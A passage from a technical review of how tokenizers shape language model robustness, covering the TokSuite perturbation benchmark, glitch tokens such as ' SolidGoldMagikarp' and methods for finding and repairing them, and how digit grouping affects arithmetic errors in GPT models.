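| GPT-4o | g / ün / say / ısı | gün / s / ay / ısı | 0.13 |
| ByT5 | 13 single bytes | the same bytes, two of them swapped | 0.11 |
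| Comma | g / ün / say / ı / s / ı | g / ü / ns / ay / ı / s / ı | 0.04 |

Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits the correct phrase into two whole words. With the error, it produces four fragments, none of which match the original tokens. ByT5's input barely changes. Comma's tokenizer already cuts the correct phrase into small pieces, so the model has learned to work with pieces and loses little accuracy when they change.

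GPT-2 doesn't fit this account. Its tokenizer also cuts the correct phrase into small pieces, and it produces seven tokens both before and after the error, yet the model's drop on Turkish typos was as large as Llama 3.2's. One phrase can't represent a whole category, but the amount of fragmentation doesn't reliably predict the size of the drop. Turkish grammar mistakes are further evidence of this. "Saatteki" ("in the hour") contains the word *saat*, and a common mistake is to write "saatdeki". Gemma 2's tokenizer cuts the correct form as sa|atte|ki and the wrong one as saat|de|ki. The second split matches the parts of the word much better, but the Gemma 2 model still had the largest drop of all on Turkish grammar mistakes, at 0.29.

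### Styled text and the XGLM exception

Unicode contains many characters that look like ordinary letters in a special style, such as script, double-struck or circled letters. People use them for decoration on social media. Readers can still recognize a word written this way, but computers encode these characters differently from ordinary letters, and most tokenizers turn them into rare tokens or raw bytes. Styled characters were the most damaging category for every model except XGLM. The other thirteen models had drops between 0.51 and 0.61, while XGLM's was 0.11.

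This is due to the normalization step in XGLM's tokenizer, which follows a Unicode standard called NFKC and replaces many styled characters with their plain equivalents. For example, the model receives "Python" in double-struck letters as plain "Python". Qwen 3 and Aya use a milder standard, NFC, which leaves styled letters unchanged, and their drops were 0.57 and 0.58.

The detailed results strongly support this explanation. On styles that NFKC can undo, XGLM lost 0.09, while the other models lost between 0.58 and 0.67. On changes that NFKC cannot undo, such as upside-down text or hyphens between letters, XGLM lost 0.53, more than any other model.

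Normalization also discards information. NFKC turns "²" into "2", so XGLM cannot distinguish a superscript from an ordinary digit and cannot output superscripts. The benefit is also narrow, since without the styling category XGLM's average drop would be 0.23, the same as Llama 3.2's.

Thirteen of the fourteen models had the same weakness on styled text, even though their tokenizers were quite different. Using one of those thirteen to catch another's errors on such text would therefore help very little.

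### Results on single questions

An average drop doesn't show whether models fail on the same questions. Two models that each miss 10 of 40 questions might miss the same 10, or have no mistakes in common. The researchers describe a handful of individual questions in an appendix. These are too few to answer this, but they show several different patterns.

Changing "The number of days in a week is" to "The number of days in a weak is" made 6 of the 14 models answer wrongly. An informal wording, "Turkey's capital turns out to be", made 3 answer wrongly. In both cases, asking a second model would often have revealed the error. The researchers point out that "week" and "weak" are both single tokens, so the misspelling doesn't break the word into pieces, and the six failures need some other explanation.

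All 14 models linked `m^3`, for cubic metres, to volume. Eight still did when the formula was between dollar signs, as in LaTeX. With braces around the 3, only the models using the TokenMonster and Qwen 3 tokenizers got it right, and they still did with extra spaces inside the formula. Because the other 12 all failed, comparing two of the 14 models would rarely have revealed the error.

Qwen 3's and Llama 3.2's tokenizers both split the version of this formula with braces into `$m`, `^{`, `3` and `}$`. The two models received the same four tokens for the formula, with the same starting embeddings, but only Qwen 3 answered correctly, so the way the formula was split can't explain the difference. Their tokenizers may have split the rest of the question differently, or the models may have learned different things about these tokens from the rest of their training.

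A drawing of methane made from letters and dashes was similarly hard. Every model recognized CH4, but only Llama 3.2 and GPT-2 recognized the drawing. The models with GPT-4o's and Tekken's tokenizers failed even though those tokenizers keep the drawing's middle line, H-C-H, as a single token, and GPT-2 succeeded even though its tokenizer splits that line.

The evidence that the tokenizer is to blame is stronger for flags. The researchers replaced "Japan" with the Japanese flag in "The capital of Japan is". Aya's tokenizer has a single token for the flag, and several others use two tokens that stand for J and P. XGLM's and mBERT's tokenizers replaced the flag with a marker for unknown text, so the input to those models no longer identified the country. Over all questions with emoji, Aya lost 0.11, mBERT 0.29 and XGLM 0.33. XGLM is by far the best model on styled letters but among the worst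 on emoji, so it would be useful to pair it with a model that has different weaknesses. However, complete input isn't enough to prevent failures on emoji, since ByT5 received every byte of the flag and still lost 0.32 on emoji questions.

The models and questions are public, so anyone could count joint failures across the whole benchmark. The three Llama 3.2 runs would be a good baseline because they show how often models with the same tokenizer miss different questions by chance.

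### Larger models and longer training

To see whether the drops are just a weakness of small models, the researchers trained the Llama 3.2 version at three sizes. The average drop was 0.26 at 300 million parameters, 0.26 at 1 billion and 0.22 at 7 billion. The drop on English noise shrank sharply with size, from 0.20 to 0.15 to 0.09, but size made no difference on styled text. Accuracy on clean questions also rose, from 0.78 to 0.93, so the largest model got many more altered questions right than the smallest. The researchers tested only one tokenizer at all three sizes, so the results can't show whether the ranking of the fourteen would hold at 7 billion parameters.

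The researchers also ran the benchmark on 20 existing models, most of them from industry and trained on far more text. The average drop was 0.16, compared with 0.24 for their own models. The existing models had smaller drops on LaTeX (0.09, compared with 0.22) and scientific notation (0.12, compared with 0.28), but the difference was less on styled text (0.46, compared with 0.53).

Altıntaş and colleagues call these improvements modest and conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than size, training time or data. Their numbers don't support that conclusion well. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base has the same tokenizer as TokSuite's Qwen 3 model and nearly the same accuracy on clean questions, 0.87 against 0.88, but its average drop is 0.11 instead of 0.26. That difference of 0.15 is larger than the 0.10 range across the fourteen tokenizers. The tokenizer can't explain it, but the two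 models differ in size, training data and length of training, so it isn't clear which of these helped.

Meta's original XGLM, with 564 million parameters, had the smallest drop among the existing models, 0.09. Its accuracy on clean questions was only 0.50, and in Farsi it was at the level of guessing, so it had little room to fall.

### How equal the fourteen models really are

The models were trained on equal numbers of tokens but different amounts of text: 100 gigabytes for ByT5, 279 for Comma and 477 for XGLM. To check whether this mattered, the researchers retrained four models on identical text. Llama 3.2's average drop went from 0.26 to 0.23, Gemma 2's from 0.26 to 0.24 and Qwen 3's from 0.26 to 0.25, while Comma's rose from 0.22 to 0.24. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that the amount of text doesn't explain robustness. But Comma's drop was clearly the smallest of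 the four in the main experiment and not after retraining, so its lead may have been luck. The four did not include ByT5 or TokenMonster, which were trained on the least text.

The models also differ in size, because a larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters. On ordinary benchmarks, the best and worst models were 4.5 percentage points apart on average over the five languages. On one test of analogies, the gap was 46 points. Size doesn't seem to be the main reason for these gaps, since the XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma 2 tokenizers all have about 250,000 tokens but their models ranked far apart.

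The experiment is also limited to small base models without post-training, and the researchers left out code because models of this size handled it too inconsistently. Comparable models from elsewhere struggle even with the easy questions. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) ran the benchmark on models with 54 other tokenizers. Average accuracy over clean and altered questions was 0.49 in English but only 0.30 to 0.32 in Turkish, Italian and Chinese, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

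Real tokenizers differ in many ways at once, and this is the hardest problem to get around. For example, TokSuite can't separate the effects of TokenMonster's unusual algorithm, small vocabulary, English-only training text and distinctive treatment of capitals. XGLM's normalization is an exception. Its effect can be isolated because the benchmark happens to include both text that normalization changes and text that it leaves alone. *TokEval* (2026) provides models for studying such properties separately, including a series with different vocabulary sizes and models whose BPE tokenizers are matched to ones built with another algorithm.

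Researchers can't yet predict a tokenizer's effect without training a model. Lopardo and colleagues compared 29 measures of tokenizers, such as tokens per word, with the performance of 159 models, including TokSuite's. None predicted performance consistently across languages, tasks and sets of models, and combining two of them hardly helped.

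## Searching whole vocabularies: glitch tokens

TokSuite's questions are ordinary text with small alterations, so they use only a small part of each vocabulary. Other researchers have checked whether a model can handle every entry in its vocabulary. The entries it can't handle are called glitch tokens. They look like the clearest case of a tokenizer-specific failure, because each is a single entry in one vocabulary, and a model with a different vocabulary usually receives the same string as several familiar pieces.

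The searches mostly support this. But models with the same tokenizer fail on only some of the same entries, because each model's training determines which entries it learns to use.

### A username that ChatGPT could not repeat

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found glitch tokens by accident in January 2023. They were sorting the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary, which GPT-3 also uses, into clusters with similar embeddings. When they looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, the same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" (the leading space is part of the token). They asked ChatGPT about these strings and found that it couldn't repeat them. It returned " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182".

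An older GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, davinci-instruct-beta, behaved more strangely. It evaded the request, insulted the researchers or spelled out unrelated words. Rumbelow and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, estimate that about 15% of its many thousands of replies contained " newcom", an ordinary token that the GPT models can repeat normally. They could not explain why. Some replies also varied between runs at temperature 0, which should always give the same answer.

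GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's tokenizer, had not been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers showed them three examples of a string being repeated and then gave them a fourth string to copy.

| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

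GPT-J copied every nonsense string, so the oddness of glitch tokens can't explain why it fails on them. The tokenizer probably splits a random string into several short tokens that the model saw many times in training. GPT-J also failed on far more glitch tokens than GPT-2 XL, although it is four times as large and receives the same tokens.

Many of the strings come from web pages that repeat the same text over and over. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are Reddit users who posted in a forum where people count upwards together, and their names appear in a chart of its most active members. Other glitch tokens come from the code of an online shop, from log files of the games Kerbal Space Program and Minecraft, and from pages about a Japanese mobile game, Puzzle & Dragons.

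The token " davidjl" comes from the username of another member of the counting forum, davidjl123. It also appears in cl100k_base, the later vocabulary that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share, so changing the tokenizer did not get rid of it. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo answered "justice" when asked to repeat " davidjl".

### How a vocabulary entry goes untrained

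Developers train the tokenizer before the model, often on a different sample of text. Suppose the tokenizer's sample contains pages that list one username thousands of times. BPE counts pairs of symbols regardless of where they occur, so it keeps merging pieces of the name until the whole name is one token. Even a single document can contain enough repetition to cause this. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several glitch tokens in StarCoder2, an open programming model, to one file that repeats a long run of fake Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be.

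The developers then assemble the model's training text, which they usually filter more carefully, so the pages with the username may drop out. The token still has a row of random starting values in the embedding table. In most models, a training step adjusts this row only if the token occurs in that step's text, so the row of a token that never occurs keeps its starting values. If the developers use weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, the row may instead end up close to zero. Either way, when a user later types the username, the model receives an embedding that contains no information about the username.

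On the output side, every training step lowers the probability of tokens that were not the correct next one. A token that never occurs in training is never correct, so the model learns not to produce it. A model asked to repeat a glitch token therefore can't identify the string, and has also learned not to produce the token that would be the simplest correct answer.

Some tokens go untrained even when the two samples match. BPE keeps every intermediate piece it makes, including pieces that later merges always absorb. In toy tokenizer A from the first section, for example, *lo* is only a step towards *low*. It never appears as a token when a model trains on the same sample, because both words in the sample start with *low*. But if a user types "lot", the model receives lo|t, and the embedding for *lo* is untrained. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" is the same kind of leftover, a fragment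 of " TheNitromeFan".

Li and colleagues asked Text-Davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, about the game studio Nitrome. With a space before the name, the tokenizer split it into "Nit" and "rome", and the model gave a sensible answer. Without the space, the model received the single token " TheNitrome", and its answer was about curry.

### Finding untrained tokens in the weights

Prompting a model with every token in its vocabulary is slow. Li and colleagues report that it typically took over a week per model. Land and Bartolo instead check the weights for signs that a token wasn't trained, and prompt the model only with the most suspicious tokens.

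The simplest clue to a glitch token is the length of its input embedding, which tends to be close to zero if weight decay has shrunk it. This doesn't work in models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2 and Gemma, which use one table for both input and output. In those models every row changes at every training step, because each step lowers the probability of the tokens that were not the right answer.

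For tied models, Land and Bartolo use the fact that this pressure moves all unused tokens in a similar direction. They start with tokens that certainly never occur, such as numbered placeholders, and average their output embeddings to get a reference vector *u*. The score for token *i*, with output embedding *Eᵢ*, is its cosine distance from this reference:

Cᵢ = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

A low score means the token points in nearly the same direction as the unused ones. In a two-dimensional example, let *u* be (1, 0). A token at (0.9, 0.1) has a score of 0.006 and is suspicious, while one at (0.2, 1) has a score of 0.80 and is probably fine. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

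The researchers then take the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious scores and put each one into three prompts that make repetition almost inevitable. One prompt shows a device that repeatedly copies its input. If the model never gives the token a probability of 1% or more, they count it as confirmed. They leave out tokens that consist of partial characters and tokens that the tokenizer never produces.

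Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. Their scores closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. They confirmed 191 glitch tokens by prompting with almost the whole vocabulary and 175 by prompting with only the top 2%, so the shortcut missed about one in twelve.

*GlitchMiner*, published at AAAI in January 2026, searches by gradient-based optimization, using the model's derivatives to guide the choice of tokens. It also relies on repetition to identify failures, as Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *GlitchPatch*.

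### Counts by tokenizer

This table groups some of Land and Bartolo's results by tokenizer. The last column divides the confirmed tokens by the size of the vocabulary.

| Tokenizer | Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 999 | 49 | 0.10% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 999 | 103 | 0.20% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
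| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 | 0.03% |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 7B | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 70B | 639 | 32 | 0.10% |
| Extended from cl100k_base | Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Extended from cl100k_base | Llama 3 70B | 2,540 | 462 | 0.36% |
| Extended from cl100k_base | Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
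| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

(The OLMo count is 178 here because it varies slightly with the score used to choose candidates.)

The highest counts are probably too low. The researchers confirmed 83% of the tokens they tested in Qwen1.5 32B, so there are probably many more untrained tokens just outside the top 2%.

Models that share a tokenizer can have very different numbers of confirmed glitch tokens. OLMo v1.7 has nearly 18 times as many as GPT-NeoX 20B. EleutherAI trained both the GPT-NeoX tokenizer and the model on the same text collection, The Pile, while Ai2 reused the tokenizer for OLMo but trained the model on other data. Land and Bartolo conclude that, apart from vocabulary size, the match between the tokenizer's training data and the model's seems to matter most. But other factors can matter too, since Gemma 2B has about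 four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B.

" SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in the GPT-2 models. All of these models receive the username as the same single token, so the failure must depend on the model's training as well as the tokenizer. GPT-2's training text was probably more similar to the text used to build the tokenizer than GPT-J's or Phi-2's was.

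Developers who reuse an existing vocabulary also inherit its bad entries. Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Stability AI's StableLM2 all have trouble with " ForCanBeConverted" or longer versions of it, which come from cl100k_base. Extending a vocabulary can add new problems. Alibaba's additions to Qwen include archaic Chinese characters and Korean characters that are valid but don't occur in normal text.

Land and Bartolo used these shared entries to predict failures in closed models. They took untrained tokens from open models that use cl100k_base entries, put them into a list of fake passwords and asked OpenAI's models to reformat the list without changing anything. Every pre-GPT-4o OpenAI model they tried mishandled many of the strings. This is much better evidence than a failure shared by one company's models, because Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI trained their models separately.

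GPT-4o's new tokenizer has its own bad entries. Land and Bartolo found several that seem to come from Chinese advertisements, such as " 天天中彩票APP", roughly "win the lottery every day app". Spam in the text used to build the tokenizer probably took up entries that could have gone to ordinary Chinese words. The character 頃 appears to make the model stop generating text.

The same researchers also compared Anthropic models from before and after a change of tokenizer. They searched Claude 2's published vocabulary for long tokens that occur inside even longer ones. Some of these caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to affect the Claude 3 models, which use a different tokenizer. Claude 3 also had new training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Still, the failures are specific enough to particular models that people use them as clues to which model a product uses.

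### Why models with one tokenizer have different lists

Li and colleagues measured the overlap directly. They tested seven models with three tokenizers on every token in each model's vocabulary. For each token, the model had to repeat the string, spell it with hyphens between the letters and state its length. A token counted as a glitch token for a model if the model failed any of these tasks. The researchers found 7,895 glitch tokens.

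| Models compared | Vocabulary size | Glitch tokens in common | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 | 100,260 | 1,827 | 65.04% |
| Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B | 32,000 | 955 | 41.76% |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 1,070 | 33.56% |

All three overlaps are well above chance. If the percentages are Jaccard similarities, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 had about 2,800 distinct glitch tokens combined. Two random lists as long as theirs would share about 54 tokens, but the models shared 1,827. The two Llama 2 models shared 1,070, compared with about 140 expected by chance.

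The kinds of token that fail also vary with the tokenizer. Strings made only of punctuation and other symbols account for 44% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's glitch tokens and 48% of GPT-4's, but 5% to 13% of those in the four models that use Llama's tokenizer. In those four models, strings with characters outside basic English text are the largest group, at 37% to 46%. Part of this difference probably reflects what each vocabulary contains.

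But many of these tokens are not glitch tokens in the original sense. Llama 2 13B gave the length of "findViewById" as 11 instead of 12, an ordinary counting error. GPT-4 refused to repeat a slur, which reflects its safety training more than its embeddings. Li and colleagues also found that glitch tokens made up, on average, more than 2% of the tokens in three widely used instruction and chat datasets. Untrained tokens should be rare in ordinary text, so the lists must include many common tokens that the models failed to spell or measure.

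This helps explain why the overlap is only partial, since larger models tend to get more spellings right. If a token's embedding is only partly trained, whether it passes may also depend on small differences between models. Even completely untrained tokens can behave differently across models, because their embeddings keep some of their random starting values. Such an embedding may happen to lie near that of a useful word in one model and near nothing meaningful in another.

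Later training also matters. Vicuna is a Llama model that other researchers fine-tuned, which changed its weights but not its tokenizer. ChatGPT stopped failing on the original tokens in February 2023, apparently because OpenAI had patched it.

More recent models show the same effect of size. Tang and colleagues used similar tests and found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 15,878 in Llama-3.1-70B, which have the same vocabulary. The two sets of glitch tokens can be at most 72% similar, even if the smaller model fails on every token that the larger one does.

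The choice of test has an even larger effect on the count. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, about a fortieth of the number Tang and colleagues found in a closely related model with the same vocabulary size. Land and Bartolo's stricter test gives a better estimate of how many entries are severely under-trained. Tang and colleagues counted all the tokens the model has trouble with in isolation, for any reason.

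### A tokenizer with fewer untrained entries

These comparisons all involve models trained for other purposes. Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025), at the Indian AI company Krutrim, ran something closer to a controlled experiment in *MUTANT*. They trained two models with the Llama 3.2 1B architecture but different tokenizers. The tokenizers were similar in size and built from the same text in Indian languages, English and code.

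The two vocabularies share their first 90%. For the last 10%, one tokenizer continues with ordinary BPE, which by then is merging rare pieces of words. The other, MUTANT-Indic, removes the rule against merging across spaces and adds common phrases such as "in the morning".

The researchers looked for untrained entries using essentially Land and Bartolo's method for tied embeddings, with dummy tokens as the reference. The model with MUTANT-Indic had far fewer tokens near the reference, likely because the common phrases in its vocabulary occur more often in training than the rare word fragments that BPE would have added.

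The two tokenizers differ only in how they fill the last tenth of the vocabulary, so the result is good evidence that tokenizer design affects how many entries go untrained. But the researchers counted untrained tokens by their embeddings, without prompting the models to see which ones cause errors. They also trained only small models, and larger ones might learn rare fragments better.

### Repairing glitch tokens by cutting them differently

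GlitchPatch, from October 2026, provides the most direct evidence about cause, because Tang and colleagues applied the re-cutting test from the first section to tens of thousands of tokens. In one of their models, "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, is a single glitch token. The model described a game about building forts when given that token, but described the icon library when given the same letters as more familiar tokens.

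The most obvious repair is to delete the merge that creates a glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves its two parts separate. When the researchers tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, it repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens, respectively, but it also broke other words that depended on the same merges. In Qwen's tokenizer, for example, removing "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure", which had been a good token. Overall, the share of the vocabulary that failed rose from 17.2% to 18.9% in Llama and from 11.9% to 12.7% in Qwen.

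GlitchPatch does not change the merges. After the tokenizer cuts the text as usual, the software replaces any known glitch token with a sequence of other tokens that spells the same string. To choose the replacement, the researchers list the ways of building the string from tokens that passed the tests and rank them by how often their tokens and neighbouring pairs of tokens fail. They then test up to eight of the top candidates on the model in full prompts. They keep the best one only if it also passes a separate set of checks, and otherwise leave the glitch token in place.

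They tested the method on ten open models from six tokenizer families. The Qwen models here have a larger vocabulary than Qwen3.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Glitch tokens | Share of vocabulary | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 22,026 | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 15,878 | 12.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 36,045 | 13.8% | 89.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 48,287 | 18.4% | 80.5% |
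| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 | 11.9% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 31,040 | 12.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 35,261 | 14.2% | 83.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 6,240 | 19.5% | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 20,444 | 13.2% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 20,426 | 15.8% | 84.5% |

On average, GlitchPatch repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens and reduced the share of the vocabulary that failed from 14.9% to 2.3%. The best competing method, GlitchCleaner, repaired 70.7% and requires adding trained weights to the model.

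Part of this improvement could come from the spelling and length tasks, since smaller tokens might make almost any string easier to spell or count. But the repair rate was still 82.2% when the researchers counted only tokens that had failed the repetition task. Splitting every glitch token into characters or bytes worked much worse, repairing at most 54% in the three models where they tried it. Repair seems to depend on finding pieces that the model has learned well. This suggests that the single token was at least part of the cause of most of these failures.

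About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens have no alternative cut. They are single bytes or other very short units, so GlitchPatch can't repair them.

GlitchPatch had small side effects. It never replaces normal tokens, so none of them got worse in the tests. On three models the researchers examined more closely, average response time rose by less than 0.1%, and scores on four general benchmarks hardly changed.

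The benefit was smaller in more realistic tasks. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and used them in exact copying, code completion and questions about named entities. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong, so passing simple tests of repetition, spelling and length doesn't mean a model can use the string properly. Some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with tokens, since a model can read a rare name correctly and still lack information about it.

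The largest commercial models may still have glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues cite forum posts about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which are much weaker evidence than a search through a whole vocabulary. GlitchPatch needs such a search for every model, and its replacement rules apply to only one version. A developer who fine-tunes a model has to rebuild the rules, even if the tokenizer stays the same. Building them took between 0.4 and 2.1 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors for the models in the study.

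## Changing how numbers are split: digit tokens and arithmetic errors

Far more people type numbers than glitch tokens. Arithmetic also makes a tokenizer's effect easy to test, because every sum has one right answer and adding commas to a number changes how the tokenizer groups its digits without changing its value.

Older GPT models grouped digits from the left and made a very regular error in the fourth digit of certain sums. Adding commas to the numbers nearly eliminated this error, which is some of the best evidence for a tokenizer-specific failure. But models with quite different number tokens share a separate error in carrying, and training can matter more than how a tokenizer splits digits.

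### Four ways to split a number

The tokenizers of GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated numbers like any other text, so strings of digits that were common in their training text became tokens. The resulting splits are irregular. *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) reports that 2249 becomes 2|249, 2250 becomes 22|50 and 2251 becomes 225|1. A model has to learn to add numbers in all of these forms.

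Most later developers replaced these learned chunks with a fixed rule. Some make each digit a separate token. Others have a token for every string of one to three digits and group digits in threes. They usually group from the left, as Llama 3.1 does, but sometimes from the right, as people do when they add commas.

The evidence for which model uses which scheme varies in quality. Singh and Strouse (*Tokenization counts*, 2024) found the rule for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's published code and checked Mistral's list of tokens. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (*1,729 vs. १७२९*, 2026) show how several newer tokenizers split the same sums. The table's entries for Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 come from Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, 2026), and those for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models come from *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language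 Models* (2026). The entries for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 come from Buckley (*Right to Left Integer Tokenization*, 2024).

| Models | Number tokens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Learned chunks | Tokenizer output |
| OpenAI, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Up to three digits, from the left | Tokenizer code |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Up to three digits, from the left | Output for GPT-4o, which shares its tokenizer with GPT-5 |
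| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Up to three digits | Research paper |
| Meta, Llama 1 and 2 | Single digits | Research paper |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Up to three digits, from the left | Tokenizer output |
| Ai2, OLMo 2 | Up to three digits | Research paper |
| Alibaba, Qwen to Qwen3 | Single digits | Alibaba's technical report |
| Mistral, Mistral 7B | Single digits | List of tokens |
| Google, Gemma 2 | Single digits | Research paper |
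| Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Up to three digits, from the left | Blog post |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single digits | Tokenizer output |
| Anthropic, Claude 2.1 | Learned chunks | Published tokenizer |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Three digits, from the right | Inferred from API responses |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Groups of digits, direction unknown | Inferred from token counts |

DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are missing because none of these sources reports how their tokenizers treat digits. The two Gemini entries may differ because the tokenizer changed, or one of them may be wrong. Gemma's tokenizer is related to Gemini's and splits numbers into single digits, which makes the older entry a little doubtful, though Buckley works at Google.

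To infer how Claude 3 groups digits, Buckley asked the model to copy "1000" and limited the number of tokens it could return. With a limit of two tokens it returned "1", and with three it returned "1000". A tokenizer that groups from the left would have produced "100" before the last zero. (The unused token seems to be an invisible one that Claude 3 puts before numbers.)

Reddy and colleagues could only count tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The expression 922,436.38 + 4,359 contains 16 digits and symbols but takes 12 tokens, so some digits must share a token. They couldn't tell from the count whether digits are grouped from the left or the right, because the commas already separate them into groups.

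### One sum, grouped two ways

Here is how the two kinds of three-digit grouping treat 7654321 + 987654 = 8641975:

| Number | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 7654321 | 765 / 432 / 1 | 7 / 654 / 321 |
| 987654 | 987 / 654 | 987 / 654 |
| 8641975 | 864 / 197 / 5 | 8 / 641 / 975 |

With grouping from the right, the tokens line up by place value, and the sum works like ordinary column addition with 1,000 possible values per column instead of ten. The last groups give 321 + 654 = 975. The middle groups give 654 + 987 = 1641, so the answer has 641 there and carries 1. The first group is then 7 + 1 = 8. In general, if *a* and *b* are the groups in one column and *c* is the carry into it,

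answer group = (a + b + c) mod 1000

carry out = ⌊(a + b + c) / 1000⌋.

When digits are grouped in threes from the left, adding 7654321 and 987654 requires the model to split tokens and recombine the pieces. The two numbers become 765|432|1 and 987|654, and their sum, 8641975, becomes 864|197|5. The token 765 represents ten-thousands, while 987 represents thousands. To produce 864, the model has to add the 98 from 987 to 765, plus a 1 carried from the remaining digits. To produce 197, it has to join the 7 left over from 987 with the 65 from 654 and add the resulting 765 to 432, which gives 1197, including the carried 1. The final 5 is the sum of the last digits, 1 and 4.

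With either grouping, the model writes the answer from left to right, so it must account for a carry before it writes the lower digits where the carry arises.

GPT-3.5 was fairly accurate on misaligned inputs like these, but much less accurate when the answer was longer than both inputs, as in Singh and Strouse's example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Split from the left, the inputs are 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, so their token boundaries line up. But 830 + 352 is 1182, or 1183 with the carry from the next group, and only 118 fits in the answer's first token. The 3 moves to the start of the second token, making the answer 118|315|36. Each token boundary in the answer is therefore one digit away from the corresponding boundary in the inputs.

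### What commas did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Singh and Strouse could send only text to OpenAI's models, so they used commas to force the digits to be grouped from the right. They gave the models 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, each after eight solved examples in the same format. Commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

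GPT-3.5 did about as well when the commas in large numbers were replaced with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs, although numbers like 8#302#080 must be very rare in its training data. This suggests that the model's familiarity with commas in large numbers isn't the only reason they help.

Separators also add tokens, and a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so the extra computation could have caused the improvement. To test this, the researchers used commas to group digits from the left, as in 830,208,0, which keeps the number of tokens in the prompt the same. This did not help and often made the answers worse. Adding spaces around the plus and equals signs did not close the gap either. The grouping itself is therefore the best explanation for the improvement.

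To find out where the errors occurred, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 another 1,300 sums and controlled the length of the answers. In 900 of them, the answer was as long as the longer input. With digits grouped from the left, the model got only 56 of these wrong, even though most had inputs of different lengths. In the other 400, the answer was longer than both inputs, and accuracy with the same grouping fell to 8.25%. With digits grouped from the right, the model got 25 of the 1,300 sums wrong.

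The errors on longer answers were consistent. In 365 of the 400 sums, GPT-3.5 got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, and it sometimes got later digits wrong too. The fourth digit is the first one in the second token, where the extra digit in the answer shifts the boundary. The number of carries in a sum made no clear difference.

GPT-3.5 seemed to be guessing this digit. Its uncertainty on the second answer token was at least 2.07, on a scale where a random choice among ten options scores 2.30, and was just as high when the model was right. The correct answer was among its five most likely choices in about half of the failures.

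With either grouping, nearly all the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a token. Missing a carry from the next token, or adding an unneeded carry, produces this error.

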